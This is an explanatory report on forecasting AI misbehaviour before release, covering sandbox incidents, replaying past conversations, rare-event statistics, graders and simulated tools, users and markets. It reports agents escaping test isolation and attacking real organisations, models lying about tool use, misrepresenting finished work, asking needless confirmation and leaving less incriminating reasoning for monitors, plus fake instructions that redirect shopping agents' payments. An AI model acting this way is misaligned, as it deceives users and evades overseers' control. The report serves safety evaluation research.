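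AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, but now requires a reason for each decision to allow it. It is also building controls that allow only specific connections, adding live monitoring, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. This last check would also help with isolation, because AISI and OpenAI both found that agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way around the rules.

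Better monitoring shortens an incident but may not prevent it. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible for an attack that took days to develop, but OpenAI made this estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for.

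The 2016 containment paper warned that strict containment might be too burdensome for competing AI projects, and urged researchers to develop the tools early, while mistakes were still tolerable. By 2026, developers were learning about their containers by testing models that could already break into real systems.

Anthropic has also changed its account of the causes. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). In its September assessment, it wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment "of this severity". It has since added a test that recreates some of the incidents' conditions by giving an agent a badly configured task with no permitted solution. Such a test encourages the agent to look for a way out, so it is safe to run only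 in an environment the agent can't escape.

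## Forecasting harm by replaying past use

The engineers who test the coding agent have to invent its customers and its colleagues' replies. A developer that has released an earlier model has a better source, the messages people actually sent to that model. It can give the same messages to the new model before release and count how often the replies are harmful. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and announced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with how OpenAI's models behaved after release.

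### Five steps

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model X and has conversations between users and its current model, Y. The method works as follows:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Let X write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
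4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count how often it occurs in X's replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. After releasing X, grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate when X answers messages from Y's conversations, and r(X) for the rate in X's real use. A forecast is good if r(X → Y) is close to r(X).

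Suppose a user asked Y for tomorrow's train times, and Y looked them up on the web. X receives the same request, makes up a timetable and claims to have found it online. The grader, another language model with written instructions, labels this reply as lying about tools. The reply counts towards X's forecast, but it can't harm the user because they never see it.

Most of the input D now comes from real use, including requests that testers would not have thought of, but the part that depends on the program is still missing. In a long conversation, X continues from earlier replies that Y wrote, and the replay doesn't show how the user would have answered X. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. Their finding is plausible for ordinary questions and answers, but less so for an agent that asks a colleague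 for permission and then deletes a table, because the harm comes only after the colleague has replied.

### The test on four releases

The study draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they reply. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details automatically. The study excludes business customers, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

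The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, sexual content, or help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or presenting a guess as certain. For these nine, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, which might contradict its answer.

Forecasts are more convincing if the forecasters don't know the outcome. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts. The team applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released.

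Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first is OpenAI's existing practice of testing new models on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. These tests exist for nine of the 20 categories. The second involves no testing and assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

### What the forecasts got right

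Someone deciding on a release may first want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team could compare deployment simulation with challenging prompts in 27 cases, one for each of the nine categories in each of the three new releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and challenging prompts did so in seven. The two methods were closer over all 27 cases, with 20 and 16 correct predictions respectively.

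Part of the difference comes from the extremism category. Every model since GPT-5 had passed all the challenging prompts in this category, so the results could not show any change, and the team counted this as a wrong answer for all three releases. Extremist replies are also very rare, though their rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation correctly predicted an increase, but only to 1.3.

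The forecast rates were usually of the right size. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The largest errors are roughly ten times as big. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
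| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, so a company that relied on the old model's record would have expected less than a third of the cases. The team predicted the new rate to within 5%.

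Across all 60 forecasts for the three new models, forecast and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and common behaviours tend to stay common from one model to the next. Even a forecaster who ignores the new model will therefore score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates don't change between models.

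### No better overall than assuming no change

The team had preregistered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat this assumption. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases the graders later counted, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 categories but not on average. The final analysis gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to deployment simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

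The April forecasts first gave p = 0.20. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old model's record seem a much worse predictor than it was. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened the challenging-prompts method. Deployment simulation still predicted rates better than challenging prompts (p = 0.047, compared with 0.006 before the corrections), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

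The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Deployment simulation's gain on lying about tools was cancelled by its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking made the result worse still. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

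Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change. Deployment simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is a fair defence, since a developer most needs a warning when something is about to change. But the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so can't use deployment simulation only where it works better.

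### Searching for new misbehaviour

Counting works only for behaviours that someone has thought to look for, so the method also includes an automated search for others. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not have it on its list at the time. The team later ran the search on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

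A search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new behaviours. The team had calculated in advance what such a result would show, assuming that the search finds any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours, which raises the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%. The conclusion that no new behaviour was more common than about 0.003% depends on the assumption about the search, which nobody has tested on a wide range of behaviours.

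### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could separate these causes by running the simulation again on GPT-5.4's own conversations:

```
r(5.4 → 5.2)     r(5.4 → 5.2)     r(5.4 → 5.4)
------------  =  ------------  ×  ------------
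   r(5.4)        r(5.4 → 5.4)        r(5.4)
```

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate, so it equals 1 if the forecast is perfect. The first fraction on the right measures the effect of changed usage by comparing old and new conversations under the same simulated conditions. The second measures how unfaithful the environment is by comparing simulated replies with real ones in the same period of use. The two errors can cancel. If changed usage doubles the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

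For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what people will write. But the errors also show that a small difference in the environment can spoil a forecast, even when the team has the exact model and real messages to give it.

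Tools are harder to reproduce than the surrounding software because a web page or a database may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI has begun to use a second model to imitate the tools' responses.

Changed usage mattered less in this study, but all the models were closely related and did similar work. Even so, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions between releases, but it suggests that the most recent conversations make the best forecasts. No choice of dates helps if the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as send email, because the old conversations will contain few requests for it.

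OpenAI has used the method for real releases despite these errors. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would count as harassment. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI expects a lower rate in real use because other safeguards also block bad replies. It also calls the method experimental and warns of "significant biases" in some estimates.

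### Public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could use the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer models write the last reply, and compared the rates of misalignment in those replies with the rates in real use.

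Old conversations from WildChat predicted misbehaviour rates better than one might expect. For the three models that Williams and colleagues studied, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for roughly comparing models, but not for deciding whether a particular rate is acceptable. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

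The forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of behaviour most related to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these at about 37 times those for the other categories. A few extreme errors probably account for much of this figure, because the average error over all eight forms of misalignment in their study, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. It isn't surprising that these forecasts were worse, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The company with the coding agent would learn little from its answers to such messages.

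The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where people use agents much less than in a tool like Codex. Nobody has yet shown how well public conversations predict the behaviour of a system that works mostly as an agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking based on Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agree almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may be a guide to dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall scores may also depend largely on everyday failures. No one has tested either ranking as a forecast of the models' behaviour in use.

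### What clean runs leave open

Suppose harm occurs in a fraction p of all replies, and a developer examines n independent replies and finds none. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The developer can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n
```

After 100,000 clean runs, the rate of harm could therefore still be as high as 0.003%. If the model sends 100 million replies a day, that is up to 3,000 harmful replies a day. After a million clean runs, there could still be up to 300 a day. To be 95% confident of no more than one a day, the developer would need 300 million clean runs, equal to three days of the model's use.

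The bound is less of a problem for a small company. If its coding agent handles 200 tasks a day, 3,000 test runs without harm are enough to show that harm will occur no more than about once every five days. Whether this is good enough depends on the harm. An agent may still be worth having if it leaves a payment check broken every five days, but not if it deletes the customer database that often.

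The formula assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the same task 3,000 times reveals very little about other tasks. The formula also assumes that the grader detects every case. If the grader misses half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below this limit would occur nearly 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

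### Extrapolating from the most dangerous messages

A run that produces no harm still contains information about the risk of harm. Language models pick among possible replies at random, so a message that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. If developers know how close each message came to producing harm, they may be able to predict what will happen with many more messages.

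Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with models made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. They call the probability that a given message produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They then asked how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of messages. Let Q(n) be the level that only one message in n exceeds. For large n, they found that it roughly follows this rule, in which C and k are constants:

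```
−ln Q(n) = C / n^k
```

The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate extremes such as the height of the worst flood in a century. Each time n becomes ten times as large, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one message in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will be about 2.67 for one message in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 messages would then produce harm about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the most dangerous of the first 1,000.

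Jones and colleagues estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous messages in each test. For their main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 messages for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to get instructions for making it. When they used 900 messages to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would fall within it if the true value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the messages instead of the ten worst.

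These tests mostly measured how likely the model was to write one specific sentence containing part of the instructions, because a computer can calculate that probability without generating thousands of replies. But a model can give the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated the replies and counted any that contained a telltale word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous message would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

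The method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the tested ones. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will break this assumption, because they will notice which wordings work and try more like them. The method also assumes that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, though they expect it to hold further. Forecasting from 1,000 messages to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. If one message in ten million contains a trick unlike anything in the test, the ten worst test messages won't reveal it.

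### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Repeating each message thousands of times is expensive, so it helps to make harmful replies more common during the test and then correct for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal calculations of models to make them less inclined to refuse. They let the altered model q write k replies x₁, …, x_k and estimated how often the original model p would do harm:

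```
estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)
```

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p(x) and q(x) are the two models' probabilities of writing reply x. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.001, so the estimate is (50 × 0.001)/500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had instead sampled 500 replies from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance that none were harmful.

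With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than with ordinary sampling. They also showed how much a single attempt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

Wording made a large difference too. Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase each request 25 times, with none of the rewordings designed as a trick. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4, another small model, from about one in a million to 19%. A developer can therefore infer little about one wording from the probability for another. Estimates for many wordings are more useful, and those for 30% of the reworded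 requests gave a good prediction of the worst cases among the other 70%.

The method requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models and single replies. For a conversation or an agent's task, they would also have to simulate what the user does next.

### When the grader is wrong

All these methods depend on a grader to recognise harm, and for rare harms even a very good grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader catches every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In a million replies:

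- 10 are harmful, and the grader flags all of them;
- about 100 are harmless, but the grader flags them anyway.

The developer counts 110 flagged replies and estimates the rate of harm at 11 per 100,000, which is 11 times the true rate. Only about 9% of the flagged replies are harmful. If the next model does harm three times as often, the count rises from 110 to 130, so a 200% increase in harm looks like an 18% increase.

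Comparing the forecast with real use doesn't reveal the mistake, because the developer uses the same grader both times. The forecast and the measured rate after release would both be 11 per 100,000, and the method would look perfect. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are the output of fixed measuring procedures that may be imperfect. Their results show how well they can predict what the graders will flag, which is the same as predicting harm only if the graders are right.

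Their graders must be better than the one in this example, at least for the rarest categories. They flagged only 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so the false-alarm rate for that category can't have been much higher. But two false alarms per 100,000 would still account for about half of the flagged replies.

OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations led graders to wrongly flag some of GPT-5.5's replies as fabricated. In its tests with challenging prompts, the model also scored badly on hate speech because the grader counted translations of hateful text as violations, though OpenAI's rules allow such translations.

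False alarms are fairly easy to deal with if the developer has permission to read the conversations, because someone can check 110 flagged replies in a day or so. Finding harmful replies that the grader missed is much harder, because they are among the other 999,890 replies.

Misbehaviour is most likely to be missed when nobody expected it. For simulations of coding agents, OpenAI uses a grader that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real records that people had rated as level 3, the grader gave a rating of at least 3 97.6% of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of each kind from the grader's instructions. The grader still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it rated fewer than half as level 3, so most would not have reached the reviewers.

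Graders that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model to write down what it is doing. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newest model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A lower count of dishonest replies could mean that the model is more honest, or that its reasoning contains less evidence of dishonesty for the grader to find.

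### Which harms the forecasts cover

The evidence is strongest for harms that a single chat reply can cause and that occur at least a few times per 100,000 replies. These include insults, sexual content, invented facts and false claims about finished work. Such harms matter when hundreds of millions of people use a model, and a developer that can predict their rates to within a factor of two or three can prepare for them.

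There is much less evidence about agents. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it predicts how often Astra misbehaves for customers. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur once in every 18,000 tasks. OpenAI later added to its report that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

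None of these studies measured how often a model commits a catastrophic act. Jones and colleagues came closest. They tested whether models would reveal parts of dangerous instructions and whether, in multiple-choice questions, models would choose to seek power or copy their own weights elsewhere. They note that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

Replaying more conversations would not fill this gap. OpenAI learned how reliable the harassment forecasts were by counting hundreds of cases after release, and nobody can do that for a harm that must not happen even once. The old conversations may also not include any situation in which the harm could occur. If the previous model had no access to a power grid, replaying its conversations will not show what a new model would do with that access.

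## Simulating the tools, people and institutions an AI system acts on

A replayed conversation gives an unreleased agent real messages to answer, but when the agent runs a command, the simulation has to return a result. If the coding agent tries to delete a customer table, the engineers need a stand-in that responds as the real database would. They also need stand-ins for the package registry, the colleagues who answer the agent's emails, and the customers whose payments pass through its code.

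One run of a coding agent can contain hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change files and services outside the conversation, and engineers often can't rebuild all of these exactly as they were. They could let the unreleased model use the live systems instead, but then it might leak private data or make damaging changes during the test, which are the harms they want to forecast. Williams and colleagues call this a dilemma. AISI's agents showed the danger of live access when they used their internet connection to act against real organisations.

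However, engineers can make a different choice for each tool. The company can give its agent an exact copy of the repository, a frozen registry and invented colleagues, as long as it knows what kind of error each introduces.

### Four kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What it keeps | What it loses | Connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | Real results, including real failures | Answers to requests nobody has made before | None |
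| Copied system | The real program's logic and stored data | Whatever happens outside after the copying | None |
| Read-only access | Real, current data | The effects of the agent's own changes | Requests go out |
| Language model that invents replies | An answer to every request | Any guarantee that the answer is right | None, unless the model has tools of its own |

A recording reproduces any tool failures from the original run, such as the registry not responding. This is useful because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. But a recording works only while the new agent does what the old one did. If the old agent listed the files in a folder and the new one opens a file, the recording has no response to return.

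A copied system is a working program, so it can answer new requests, but it may respond differently from the original. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such environments, bases its test of fidelity on whether the environment behaves like the real system, because a task may run without trouble in one that doesn't.

The company can't copy systems it doesn't own, such as a bank's payment service, so its engineers have to write a substitute program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a way to check such a substitute. The researchers took records of real tool calls, worked out what data the real tool must have held before each call, loaded the same data into the substitute and compared the replies. Substitutes based on observations of the real tool scored about three times as high on similarity of wording as substitutes based on its documentation alone.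 The documentation-only versions tended to give general error messages instead of the real service's specific codes. An agent chooses its next step partly by reading these messages, so one that would stop at "account locked" may keep trying after "request failed".

Read-only access to real systems weakens isolation just as live downloads do, because the agent's requests still go out. If the agent puts the database password into a web search, the password ends up in the search company's logs. Reading can also have side effects, for example when opening a message sends a receipt, or when thousands of requests slow a service down for other people. Read-only access also makes the simulated world inconsistent, because a file the agent deletes in the simulation is still there when it looks on the real server.

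Testers can use a language model to simulate an agent's tools, without copying the tools or connecting to the real ones. Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with ToolEmu. When the agent calls a tool, a second language model writes what the tool might have returned, so testers can give the agent a simulated bank account without building banking software. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, so nearly a third of the failures it found may not have been real.

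*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* also finds more unsafe behaviour in more realistic test environments than in less realistic ones that test for similar risks. If realism is the cause, a test that finds no unsafe behaviour in a less realistic environment understates the risk. But the environments come from different benchmarks, and differences in their tasks and graders could explain some of the gap.

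### Right replies, wrong data

Testers can combine recorded results with generated ones. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) instructs its simulator to reuse a result from a reference conversation if there is one, and otherwise to generate a reasonable one. A drawback of this method is that a generated result can be reasonable but wrong.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven language models a tool's program code, all the data it held and a single call to it, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. They then compared the predictions with what the real program did. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time. When a call changed something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. They were right 36%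 to 72% of the time when there was one change, and at most 4% of the time when there were five.

Many of these mistakes don't show in the reply. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong predictions about calls with three or more changes came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer's account, and the real system automatically cancels the customer's open orders. The simulator reports that the account is gone, as the real system would, but leaves the orders in place. The transcript looks normal, so the engineers don't learn that the agent's command also cancels orders.

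The test was too strict in some ways. A prediction counted as wrong if a single field differed, and some fields contained the time of the call, which the models couldn't know. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. In another way the test was easier than a long run, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data before every call. In a long run, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier output, including the mistakes.

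*GlobeBench* (2026) notes that simulators also sometimes block an action that the real system would have accepted, based on a false rule violation. This can hide harm that the agent would do in real use, so engineers should count the agent's attempts as well as their results.

Grading a simulator's replies is difficult for a related reason. The grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) state that the simulator can't see the real system. Graders are supposed to compare its output with the real output for format and verifiable facts, and check that it fits what happened earlier. This is a fair way to compare simulators, but a simulator that describes an unseen folder as empty may get the format right and contradict nothing, even if the real folder holds the company's only backup.

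### OpenAI's 120,000 coding runs

OpenAI tested how realistic invented replies can become when the simulator has more to work with. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original runs. The team replayed them with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and used another copy of GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator four aids:

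- the original run, so that it could answer an identical command identically and a similar command similarly;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could carry out commands that needed no network;
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator thus drew on recordings, a copied system and live data, and invented only what these didn't supply. Giving the read-only access to the simulator rather than to GPT-5.5 separates the untested model from the network only partly, because what the simulator looks up depends on GPT-5.5's requests.

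To measure realism, the team also used GPT-5.4 as a judge. It received the beginning of a conversation and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Every aid the team tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

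The rise shows that the aids removed most of the signs this judge had used to recognize the simulation, but not that the simulated replies were correct. The judge had to choose the ending that looked real, and the *EnvSimBench* results show that a reply can easily look right and contain wrong data.

The number is also weak because the judge and the simulator were the same model, and may have shared the same errors about what a tool's output looks like. Over eight rounds, the team also improved the simulator's instructions against this judge, and improved the judge's instructions too. A different model, or an engineer who knows the repository, might catch flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. GPT-5.4 had also produced the real ending and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, which gave the judge an extra clue and makes the result more impressive. But if the judge rated GPT-5.5's work as more convincing, that could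 have hidden errors in the simulated tools.

An average of 49.5% is also compatible with large errors in particular cases. The judge may have been guessing on every pair, or it may have recognised every simulation that involved a database and been fooled by nearly all the others. In the second case, the average would be a poor guide for a company worried about its customer database.

OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, and reports that the rates of misbehaviour in the simulation were "just about" within the margins of error of the real ones. This more direct check matters more than the judge's opinion, because the company wants to predict rates of misbehaviour. But a model that replays its own runs will often follow the same path, so the original recording helps the simulator most in this case. A new model departs from that path more often, and Williams and colleagues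 acknowledge that the recording is then less useful. They also limited the experiment to runs for which they had the complete code, which favours the simulator.

### Simulated users are too helpful

Colleagues and customers are harder to copy than code. Testers usually ask a language model to play them, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. Then 31 language models played the same customers, dealing with the same customer-service agent.

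The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent appear more successful than it was with people. These models tended to give all the details at once and to be patient when something went wrong. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were politely worded, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

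More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also told a model to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The trial covered only 50 tasks, so better instructions may still work.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test that relies on them is least informative about how the agent will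 treat these groups.

Both studies measured success at a task, not harm. Still, a company that tests its agent only with patient colleagues who explain themselves fully won't find out how it behaves with an angry colleague who leaves out much of the information.

People also change as they get used to a system. Suppose the coding agent asks for permission before every risky command. At first, a colleague reads each request carefully. After 200 sensible requests he approves them without looking, including the 201st, which would delete the wrong table. A simulated colleague with fixed instructions reads the 201st request as carefully as the first and refuses it. The engineers could tell the simulated colleague to become careless, but they would have to decide how quickly, and the test result would depend mostly on that decision. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study acted out separate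 conversations, so the study can't show how quickly people become careless.

### Markets of agents

Some harms appear only when many agents deal with one another. To study these without risking anyone's money, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built an artificial market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents acting for customers search the market for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

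The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, the advantage was only 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing first offers 60% of the time and third offers 13.3% when it hired contractors. A test with a single seller could not have revealed this tendency, because the agents would have had no other offers to choose from.

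Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only about 4% with GPT-4o.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat with fake awards, made-up reviews, false warnings about competitors, and text that imitated instructions to the customer's agent. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did influence GPT-4o and two smaller models, which often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used fake instructions.

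The experiment leaves out how the market would respond. Bansal and colleagues point out that their markets are static, with agents that don't learn from earlier deals. They expect real businesses to notice the preference for first offers and invest in speed instead of quality, but the simulated businesses couldn't. The cheats were also limited to a fixed list of tricks, whereas a real fraudster whose fake award fails will try something else. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the agents have a weakness, but much poorer evidence of how much damage it would do.

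The company could let the agents in such a market learn, but it would have to guess how its competitors' agents learn, since it can copy only its own. It would also have to guess how banks and regulators would react. A regulator might ban automatic payments after the first large fraud or do nothing for two years, and the simulated damage would depend heavily on which response the company assumed.

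### A 1% error after seven steps

Simulating effects that take months to appear requires each step to start from the result of the last. If engineers simulate a year of a market week by week, the prices in week 2 depend on the simulated prices in week 1, including any error in them. That error can grow or shrink in later weeks, depending on the process being simulated.

Suppose the simulated price is 1% too high at the start, and the reactions of buyers and sellers double the error at each step. If e₀ is the initial error and g is the factor by which it grows, then:

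```
error after n steps = e₀ × gⁿ

n:        0    1    2    3    4     5     6     7
error:    1%   2%   4%   8%   16%   32%   64%   128%
```

After seven steps, the error is larger than the price. Halving the initial error to 0.5% delays this by only one step, and delaying it by ten steps requires an initial error about 1,000 times smaller.

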